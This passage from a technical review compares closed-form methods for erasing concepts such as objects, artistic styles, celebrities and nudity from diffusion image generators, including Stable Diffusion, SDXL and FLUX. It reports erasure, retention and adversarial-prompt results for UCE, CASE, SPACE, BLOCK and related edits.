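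In tests on ten objects with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images after double projections and in 7.8% after UCE. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projections and by 6.7 with UCE. Results on version 1.5 were similar.

Most of the difference in erasure between the two methods has little to do with the projections. UCE left the golf ball recognisable in 56% of images and the cassette player in 12%, while on the other eight objects the two methods averaged 1.3% and 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two failures to UCE editing only the last token of a phrase. When "sphere" replaces "golf ball", the model in effect receives "golf sphere" and still draws a golf ball. Gandikota and colleagues had erased the same object almost completely, so the weakness depends on the replacement.

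When Zhang and colleagues edited every token, UCE's recognition rate fell from 12% to 2%, the same as with double projections. They report these figures for the golf ball, but the numbers match their results for the cassette player. Accuracy on other objects fell by 16.2 points with this version of UCE and by 3.3 points with double projections, so the null-space constraint does improve preservation.

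Exact protection still didn't preserve the other objects perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes, the position of a word in the prompt and the mixing of words inside the text encoder. Their formula for position adds a position vector to the word's vector. That sum describes the encoder's input, but $W_k$ and $W_v$ act on its output, where position and context are already mixed. In either case, the constraint protects a word's embedding as computed in one short phrase, and the same word has a different embedding in another sentence.

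Zhang and colleagues tested double projections on objects and styles, but not on nudity, reworded prompts or adversarial prompts. Their results therefore support using the method to spare other concepts, but don't show whether it is harder to circumvent. In the invented example, the exact constraint moves the paraphrase's component along the target from 0.28 to 0.72, further than the null-space edit with a ridge term did.

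### Rotating the keys

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues against adding anything to the weights. It treats each column of a projection matrix as a neuron with a length and a direction. An additive edit $W+\Delta$ changes the lengths, the directions and the angles between columns together. In tests on pictures of a cat, halving all the weights had almost no effect. Applying the same rotation to every column changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. The researchers conclude that the directions encode the meaning and that the angles between them keep the model working.

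They therefore look for a matrix $Q$ that rotates all the outputs of a layer together, possibly with a reflection:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\lVert QW_{\text{old}}C-W_{\text{old}}C^*\rVert_F^2+\lVert QW_{\text{old}}C_0-W_{\text{old}}C_0\rVert_F^2$$

This is UCE's objective with a restriction on the new matrix. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the products between old and desired outputs matter. These form the matrix

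$$M=W_{\text{old}}\,(C^*C^\top+C_0C_0^\top)\,W_{\text{old}}^\top$$

and if its singular value decomposition is $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, the best rotation is $Q=UV^\top$. Mathematicians have known this result since 1966 as the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

Matching every target with its own replacement creates conflicts when there are many targets. The final method relaxes this requirement by comparing the subspace of the targets' outputs with that of the replacements' outputs, and penalising only the part of the rotated target subspace that is perpendicular to the replacement subspace. If $R$ and $R_*$ are the projections onto the target and replacement subspaces, the term $-\lambda_e(I-R_*)R$ replaces the product $C^*C^\top$ in $M$. In a test that erased 100 celebrities, this change lowered the share of erased people whom a detector recognised from 7.6% to 3.4%, and raised the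 share for other people from 91.4% to 94.4%.

The argument against additive edits is less convincing than the results. Rotating each column separately scrambles a matrix far more than a UCE edit does, so the cat pictures don't show that the additive form causes UCE's problems. SPEED also adds its change to the weights, yet it kept 98.4% accuracy on unerased objects, compared with 98.6% for the rotation. A rotation also discards nothing, since it only moves outputs. The method rotates only the keys, which determine where a token has influence, so the values for "nudity" are unchanged.

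Even so, the results for nudity are good. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity at a threshold of 0.6. The extra rounds are RECE's.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52% | 63% | 98% |
| UCE | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| RECE | 14% | 20% | 18% |
| Rotation | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| SPEED with extra rounds | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Rotation with extra rounds | 5% | 1% | 0% |

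The rotation did better than UCE and RECE on all three sets, and its FID was about the same as UCE's. But SPEED matched its rates on both adversarial sets when given extra rounds, so the rounds matter at least as much as the rotation against these prompts. The adversarial prompts also came from existing collections. The researchers did not run UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D, which search for prompts that make the edited model produce the erased concept.

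### CASE: directions from the picture in progress

All of these methods start from the text encoder's output for chosen phrases. Moon and colleagues instead take the directions for CASE from cross-attention activations, which did much better than text embeddings in their classifier test.

The method needs a set of target prompts and a set of prompts to protect. For artists, characters and celebrities, these are the six short templates with the name and the 54 prompts for other concepts that the classifier test also used. The edit then proceeds as follows:

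1. For each prompt, run the original model for ten denoising steps from each of ten random starting noises.
2. At every step and in each of the 16 cross-attention layers, record the activation and average it over all locations in the picture.
3. In each layer, compute the singular value decomposition of the target vectors, and keep the leading directions until they account for 95% of the variation. Do the same for the protected vectors.
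4. Form the two projections and combine them into $E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$.
5. Replace $W_k$ with $EW_k$ and $W_v$ with $EW_v$.

The multiplication is now on the left because the activations live in the space of the projections' outputs, not in the space of text embeddings. For the values this has a useful consequence. An activation is a weighted average of values, $o=\sum_i a_iv_i$, so for given attention weights

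$$\sum_i a_i\,(Ev_i)=E\sum_i a_iv_i=Eo$$

Editing $W_v$ therefore removes the target directions from the layer's output, whatever wording produced them. If a paraphrase produces similar activations, they lose the same directions, even if its text embedding is very different from the target's. In Stable Diffusion this holds only approximately, because each layer has several attention heads with their own weights, and $E$ mixes them.

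The reason for applying the same $E$ to the keys is less clear. Keys have the same length as values, so the multiplication is possible, but the layer compares keys with queries and never adds them to its output. Directions found in averages of values need not be meaningful for keys. Moon and colleagues took the choice of matrices from CURE.

Each layer also gets its own $E$, whereas UCE applies the same linear map in all of them. This should make it harder to find one input that restores the concept in every layer.

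The whole procedure takes about a minute on one graphics card, compared with a second or two for UCE. Nearly all of that minute must go into generating images, since the algebra is no harder than CURE's.

### What CASE removes and what it costs

Moon and colleagues compared CASE with other methods on ten concepts from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and checked the images for nudity with NudeNet.

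| Concept | Measure | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three styles | Target proportion | 0.655 | 0.372 | 0.427 | 0.207 |
| | Adversarial prompts | 0.555 | 0.327 | 0.382 | 0.174 |
| | Retention | 0.636 | 0.140 | 0.587 | 0.601 |
| Three characters | Target proportion | 0.855 | 0.011 | 0.463 | 0.077 |
| | Adversarial prompts | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.295 | 0.114 |
| | Retention | 0.663 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
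| Three celebrities | Target proportion | 0.685 | 0.002 | 0.482 | 0.102 |
| | Adversarial prompts | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.044 |
| | Retention | 0.621 | 0.474 | 0.589 | 0.607 |
| Nudity | Target proportion | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.016 |
| | Adversarial prompts | 0.731 | 0.427 | 0.592 | 0.027 |
| | Retention | 0.609 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.402 |

CASE left nudity in 1.6% of images from varied prompts and 2.7% from adversarial ones, by far the lowest rates of any closed-form method in the comparison. The best fine-tuned method, MACE, left it in 6.0% and 9.6%. Searches that adapt to the edited model were more successful against CASE, and the strongest brought nudity back in 34.7% of attempts. That is still far below UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates against UCE and the fine-tuned methods, which were above 80%.

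UCE is still the better choice for removing a named character or person. It left celebrities in 0.2% of images, while CASE left them in 10.2%. The toy example suggests that this is because CASE keeps the part of the target that lies in the protected subspace, and portraits of different celebrities have much in common. The same property helps CASE preserve other celebrities. Their retention was 0.607 with CASE and 0.474 with UCE, and CASE's figure was close to the unedited model's 0.621.

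For nudity, the pattern reverses. CASE erased much more than UCE, but it lowered retention, measured here on words close to "nudity", from 0.609 to 0.402, while UCE lowered it only to 0.571. General picture quality was only slightly worse with CASE, which had an FID of 14.32 on COCO compared with 13.95 for UCE.

Much of this loss probably occurs because Moon and colleagues left the protected set empty for nudity, as the benchmark has no comparable concepts to protect. The map is then $I-P_F$. As described, the decomposition doesn't first subtract an average from the activations, so the leading directions include whatever pictures of nude people share with pictures in general. In the other categories, $P_R$ protects this common part.

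The choice of detector matters here too. In the earlier version of their study, Moon and colleagues used Q16, which rates the whole image, to judge what are probably the same edited models.

| Method | Varied prompts, NudeNet | Varied prompts, Q16 | Adversarial prompts, NudeNet | Adversarial prompts, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.377 | 0.515 | 0.731 | 0.623 |
| UCE | 0.196 | 0.514 | 0.427 | 0.629 |
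| CURE | 0.263 | 0.512 | 0.592 | 0.646 |
| CASE | 0.016 | 0.352 | 0.027 | 0.335 |

CASE's near-perfect score applies only to exposed body parts. Q16 still classified its pictures as inappropriate for about a third of the prompts. Of the three edits, only CASE clearly lowered this rate, but the fine-tuned methods ESD and Receler lowered it further on varied prompts.

CASE also becomes less precise as the number of erased concepts grows. The CLIP score for concepts meant to be preserved was 25.1 after one erasure, 21.6 after 50 and 19.6 after 100. After 100 erasures, UCE scored 17.3 on the same measure and suppressed the erased concepts about as much as CASE did.

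### What the directions depend on

Moon and colleagues varied one part of the procedure at a time. Switching to text embeddings nearly tripled the mean target proportion from 0.139. Recording only one denoising step raised it to 0.741, which made the edit useless. The model's input at a single step is almost all noise, and the activations apparently contain too little of the concept. Using one starting noise instead of ten strengthened the erasure, lowering the target proportion to 0.088, but it also lowered retention from 0.606 to 0.531. Directions from a single starting noise probably include incidental features of those particular pictures that other concepts also need.

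The researchers also changed the prompts, using Pikachu as the target. With the six templates and 54 protected prompts, the target proportion was 0.469 for text directions and 0.139 for activations. They then replaced the templates with sentences from the benchmark, which place the character in varied scenes. Six sentences lowered the figure for text directions to 0.251, and 50 lowered it to 0.163. But retention with text directions fell from 0.520 with six sentences to 0.441 with 50. With activations, the erasure was already strong with six sentences and hardly changed with 50, while retention rose from 0.531 to 0.607.

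Adding examples thus has opposite side effects in the two spaces. In text space, each new sentence brings words for places and actions that other prompts also use, and the edit removes some of those words' directions along with the character's. In activation space, the extra pictures seem to average out such details. The comparison somewhat favours both kinds of directions, because the sentences came from the same collection as the test prompts.

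Erasure with activations also weakened less as the protected set grew. As the number of protected prompts rose from 0 to 180, the target proportion for Pikachu increased from 0.079 to 0.559 with text directions, but reached only 0.221 with activations. Retention stopped improving at about 54 prompts, so a longer list mostly weakened the erasure. Moon and colleagues call the protected set essential because both kinds of edit badly damaged other characters without it. They suggest that later methods build the set automatically from concepts with similar activations.

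*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) uses a different method, CARE, which changes the values directly and leaves the weights as they are. CARE uses the covariance of protected examples to choose the direction to remove, downweighting components that those examples depend on.

### How much of the nudity result comes from the prompts

CASE's edit for nudity has no protected set, and it also uses different prompts from CASE's other edits. Templates such as "a photo of" don't work with the word "nudity", so CASE used the 50 I2P prompts that most reliably yield inappropriate pictures. Few of these prompts name what they produce. CURE used three words. A comparison of the two methods therefore can't separate the effect of the source of the directions from the effect of the examples used to compute them.

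The experiment that replaced activations with text embeddings doesn't settle the matter, because it seems to have left out nudity. Its mean retention for CASE was 0.606, which is close to the average for styles, characters and celebrities. Including nudity's 0.402 as a fourth category would have lowered the mean to about 0.55.

The Pikachu results suggest that the prompts account for a good part of the gain. With fifty varied sentences, text directions reached a target proportion of 0.163, nearly as low as the 0.139 that activations reached with six templates. With templates and an empty protected set, text directions reached 0.079. The nudity edit has both advantages, varied prompts and an empty protected set. For Pikachu, activations mainly improved retention at a similar level of erasure, but CASE's retention for nudity is poor.

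AdaVD removes the part of each value vector that lies along the target's own value, so it works in the same output space as CASE's value edit but takes its direction from the concept's name alone. In Moon and colleagues' tests, it erased all three celebrities completely from ordinary prompts. It had no effect on nudity, with a target proportion of 0.382 compared with 0.377 for the unedited model. This hints that moving the edit to the output space is not enough when the direction comes only from the name, but AdaVD also differs from CASE in other ways, including how it decides when to intervene.

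Activations may still matter for erasing nudity. The 50 prompts describe very different scenes, and the Pikachu test suggests that a text subspace wide enough to cover them would also remove much ordinary language. A direct test would be to build a text subspace from the same 50 prompts, also without a protected set, and compare the two edits at equal retention. Giving both edits a protected set of clothed people in similar scenes would show whether CASE can keep its low rate of nudity without losing a third of the neighbouring concepts.

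## Larger models and other architectures

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. In those models the prompt alone determines the embeddings, which reach the U-Net only through the key and value projections. Later image generators differ on one or both points. The least-squares formula works for any matrix that multiplies a fixed text embedding, so its usefulness depends on whether a model has such matrices and whether the text can also influence the image by another route.

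### Where the edit goes in newer models

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023, still has a U-Net with cross-attention. It runs the prompt through two text encoders and joins their outputs, so each token has an embedding of 2,048 numbers instead of 768. It has 70 cross-attention layers instead of 16, and *Empty SPACE* reports that the key and value projections grow from 19 million to 340 million weights. The formula for the edit stays the same, but the map $T$ becomes a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, and the developer multiplies it into 140 projections instead of 32. *TRCE* edits only the first half of SDXL's U-Net to save computation, so the remaining layers keep their original keys and values. SDXL also feeds a summary vector of the whole prompt into the U-Net along with the number of the denoising step, and editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ doesn't affect that route.

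FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024, replace the U-Net with a transformer that treats the prompt and the picture as two sequences of tokens. The two sequences exchange information in joint attention, which *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) writes as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_t\oplus Q_i]\,[K_t\oplus K_i]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_t\oplus V_i]$$

Here $t$ stands for text, $i$ for image, and $\oplus$ concatenates two lists of tokens. Text tokens now have their own queries, so they take in information from the image, and each layer passes changed text vectors to the next. After the first layer, the input to a text projection depends on the noise and the denoising step as well as the prompt, so there is no longer a single $c$ to put into the formula. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how some FLUX.1 blocks keep text and image separate except in attention,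 while others process both with the same weights. Editing a key or value matrix in a block with shared weights therefore also changes the image tokens' keys and values.

The text is still fixed at one point, the linear layer that converts the text encoder's output to the transformer's width. *TRCE* follows the latest UCE software and edits this layer in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Zhang and colleagues, who developed double projections, also edit FLUX's embedding layers. The formula then changes very few matrices, and every later layer receives the redirected text.

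FLUX.1 has a second text input, a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reports that the researchers had to intervene on this input too to suppress a concept effectively in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. FLUX.1 also takes its token embeddings from T5, an encoder in which each token draws on the whole prompt, not only the words before it. The embedding of a short target phrase may therefore be a poorer guide to the embeddings of the same words in a long sentence.

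FLUX.2 gets its text input from a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, which wraps the prompt in a fixed template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that across 553 prompts, 92% of the attention from image to text went to template tokens and 8% to the user's words. The paper argues that the template tokens store the prompt's meaning. If so, an edit inside the transformer that redirects only the target word's token would miss much of the text information that the image tokens receive.

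Autoregressive generators predict an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. One such model, Infinity, computes its text embeddings once and feeds them to cross-attention in every layer, so UCE can edit Infinity's $W_k$ and $W_v$ just as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For these edits, Infinity is more like Stable Diffusion 1.4 than FLUX is, even though Infinity generates images differently.

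### Whether size weakens the edit

Most tests on these newer models concern styles, objects or characters. The evidence on nudity comes mainly from I2P prompts on SDXL, an SDXL variant, and FLUX.1, with one set of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*Empty SPACE* reports that closed-form edits are much less effective on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, especially for styles and nudity. Its nudity counts only partly support this. On 142 I2P prompts, UCE reduced the number of nude images by 41% on version 1.5 and by 39% on SDXL. The reduction shrank more for RECE, from 74% to 62%, and for SPEED, from 28% to 16%.

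The evidence on styles is mixed too. After UCE edited SDXL to erase Van Gogh's style, CLIP still matched 86% of the images to him, down from 100%. But UCE can evidently fail on styles in a small model as well. In a small test in *TRCE* on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, a language model that judges images found his style in 90% of UCE's images, down from 95%.

The proposed explanation is that SDXL spreads a concept's information over many more weights. This is unconvincing for UCE, because the same $T$ multiplies every projection and redirects the target equally well however many projections there are. The summary vector that bypasses cross-attention could contribute, as could a stronger network's ability to infer a style from the rest of the prompt. Putting more weight on erasure gradually ruined UCE's images on SDXL without cleanly removing Van Gogh.

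Moon and colleagues provide better evidence of a weakness in larger models. They tested CASE, which removes directions measured in cross-attention activations, on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, and compared it with an edit that takes its directions from text embeddings. With text directions, the target character appeared at close to its original rate over much of the range of settings. With activation directions, it appeared much less often on FLUX, and on SDXL it became rarer as the edit removed more directions. Other characters were preserved comparatively well.

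In Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, removing text directions with no protected set had almost eliminated Pikachu. The edits to the larger models had no protected set either, so protection can't explain the failure. But the tests covered only characters, with 1,000 images for each, and the text edit removed directions instead of redirecting a phrase as UCE does. The tests don't show that CASE's low nudity rate carries over to SDXL or FLUX.

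### SPACE: erasing with sparse weights

SPACE, the method introduced in *Empty SPACE*, adds a penalty to the UCE objective $L(W)$ that pushes weights to exactly zero:

$$\min_W\; L(W)+\eta\sum_{a,b}|w_{ab}|$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Absolute values have a corner at zero, so this problem has no one-step solution. SPACE solves it with a standard algorithm called FISTA, which keeps a working matrix $\theta$ next to the weights $W$. Both start at $W_{\text{old}}$, and a number $s$ starts at 1. With the target embeddings in $C$, their replacements in $C^*$ and the protected embeddings in $C_0$, each round has four steps:

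1. Compute the gradient of the UCE objective at $\theta$:
$$G=2(\theta C-W_{\text{old}}C^*)C^\top+2\mu(\theta-W_{\text{old}})C_0C_0^\top+2\lambda(\theta-W_{\text{old}})$$
2. Move to $\theta-G/\ell$, where $\ell=2\big(\sigma_{\max}(CC^\top)+\mu\,\sigma_{\max}(C_0C_0^\top)+\lambda\big)$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. This makes the step small enough for the algorithm to converge.
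3. Move every entry towards zero by $\eta/\ell$, and set entries that would cross zero to zero. The result is the new $W$.
4. Compute $s'=(1+\sqrt{1+4s^2})/2$. Set the new $\theta$ to $W+\frac{s-1}{s'}(W-W_{\text{previous}})$, which continues in the direction of the last change, and replace $s$ with $s'$.

If $\eta/\ell$ were 0.01, the third step would turn 0.03 into 0.02 and −0.004 into 0. The researchers run 1,000 rounds, which takes less than two minutes on SDXL, compared with 17 minutes for fine-tuning with Concept Ablation. SPACE is closed-form only in a loose sense, because it uses gradient descent. But it solves a small least-squares problem whose gradient has an explicit formula, so it needs no images and no pass through the generator.

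The penalty also shrinks weights that have little to do with the target. With no phrases, the objective would split into a separate problem for each weight, $\lambda(w-w_{\text{old}})^2+\eta|w|$, whose solution moves the weight towards zero by $\eta/(2\lambda)$. In the style tests, $\lambda$ was 1 and $\eta$ was 0.0225, so every weight smaller than about 0.011 would become zero and all others would shrink by that amount. SPACE therefore prunes the text projections in general as well as redirecting the target. This pruning can discard information, unlike UCE's $T$, which is usually invertible.

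The style results fit that interpretation. The table shows the percentage of SDXL images that CLIP matched to each artist after an edit to erase Van Gogh's style.

| Method | Van Gogh (erased) | Picasso | Warhol | Hokusai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| UCE | 86 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| SPEED | 92 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Concept Ablation | 76 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| SPACE | 72 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

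SPACE erased Van Gogh most thoroughly, but it damaged Picasso's style even more than Van Gogh's. The paper says SPACE balances erasure and preservation best, yet Concept Ablation looks better here. When Monet was erased as well, Picasso stayed at 92%, so the damage is also hard to predict.

After the same 1,000 rounds without the penalty ($\eta=0$), the pictures resembled UCE's, with Van Gogh's style intact, so the penalty is essential. Running SPACE with the penalty but no target phrase would show how much of the erasure comes from pruning alone.

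The adversarial tests for nudity used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity at a threshold of 0.6.

| Prompts | Unedited | UCE | RECE | SPACE, moderate | SPACE, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 66.9 | 39.4 | 17.6 | 21.1 | 2.8 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.2 | 65.3 | 17.9 | 27.7 | 24.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 71.6 | 61.9 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 6.3 |

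SPACE did much better than UCE on all three sets of adversarial prompts, though RECE was more resistant to Ring-A-Bell. The prompts came from fixed lists made for the original Stable Diffusion, so they don't test a prompt search that adapts to the edited model, and they provide no evidence about SDXL.

On SDXL, I2P prompts produced 61 nude images before any edit, 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. UCE erased "nudity", while SPACE replaced the more specific "nude woman" with "woman with clothes". The researchers used different phrases because UCE did worse with the specific ones, but this means the comparison reflects the phrases as well as the sparsity.

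In Juggernaut-XL, a variant of SDXL, a stronger penalty removed more nudity but also changed unrelated images more. The model produced 78 nude images before the edit and 55 after UCE. With the penalty, the number fell from 48 to 19 as $\eta$ rose from 0.025 to 0.04, while an FID-like measure of change in unrelated images rose from 0.004 to 0.011.

SPACE sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights it edits to zero. When compressed, these weights take up about 190 to 210 megabytes instead of 630. This makes it easier to store or send many different edits, but the edited model needs as much memory as before to generate a picture. The paper also reports that erasing objects and celebrities often doesn't require sparsity.

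### Tests on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity

Zhang and colleagues erased ten objects from FLUX, one at a time. A classifier recognised the erased object in 90.6% of images before the edit, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after double projections. UCE removed five objects completely but left the golf ball in 76% of images, the gas pump in 73% and the church in 63%. Recognition of the other nine objects fell by 2.2 percentage points with UCE and 0.6 with double projections. Editing the input layer can therefore work very well for objects, at least when the prompt names them.

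*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, from June 2026, covers more models. It compares UCE with LocoEdit, which changes only a few layers, on ten styles and twenty objects. In this comparison, UCE edited the key and value projections in all attention layers, including those of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers classified the images with LLaVA, a vision-language model, and reported how often it did not find the target. The table instead shows the percentage of images in which LLaVA still found it.

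| Model | Styles: unedited | UCE | LocoEdit | Objects: unedited | UCE | LocoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 62.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 95.3 | 12.6 | 64.3 |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 38.8 | 31.4 | 18.7 | 95.6 | 27.5 | 14.3 |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 63.2 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 96.4 | 24.7 | 11.3 |

UCE apparently removed no styles from FLUX, since LLaVA failed to find the target style in 67% of the edited model's images and 68% of the unedited model's. UCE did erase most objects from every model. LocoEdit worked much better on Infinity, where the text stays fixed, than on the two models with joint attention. Its usual way of finding the important layers assumes fixed text, so the researchers instead chose the three layers whose removal most reduced the match between image and prompt.

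UCE's side effects were larger than in the double-projections test. LLaVA recognised the other objects in about 82% of images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 69% from the Infinity models, down from about 95%. The difference may favour editing the input layer instead, though the two studies used different objects and classifiers. UCE's scores dropped sharply when the researchers removed ten concepts one after another, each time editing the already edited weights. Solving for all ten at once worked better, so a developer adding a concept should recompute the whole edit from the original weights.

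For nudity, UCE did better on FLUX than its style results would suggest. NudeNet-style counts on I2P fell from 605 to 173, a 71% reduction, the same as Gong and colleagues found on Stable Diffusion 1.4. LocoEdit left 335, and EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method, left 199. UCE had the worst picture quality of the three, with an FID of 30.7, up from 21.3 before the edit.

UCE remained weak against adversarial prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, P4D's prompts for unsafe content succeeded in 67.3% of attempts before the edit and 41.2% after. The study's other attacks may also cover violence or styles. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell only from 63.7% to 52.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 29.2% to 26.1% on FLUX. FLUX's rates are lower mostly because it produced the concepts from these prompts less often even before the edit.

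The study's own method, BLOCK, also intervenes where the text enters. It replaces the input layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce that layer's output with only 32 active features per token. To erase a concept, it finds the features that the concept's words activate and changes their output to that of an empty prompt. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it does the same for the pooled route. Training takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and each erasure then takes about a second.

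BLOCK left styles in 11% of FLUX's images and objects in 7%, both lower than UCE's rates. Its I2P count for nudity was 153, only slightly below UCE's 173, but its FID was much better at 22.8. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 12.3% of attempts on FLUX and 34.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. BLOCK still selects features from the words that name the concept, so a paraphrase that activates other features could get past it.
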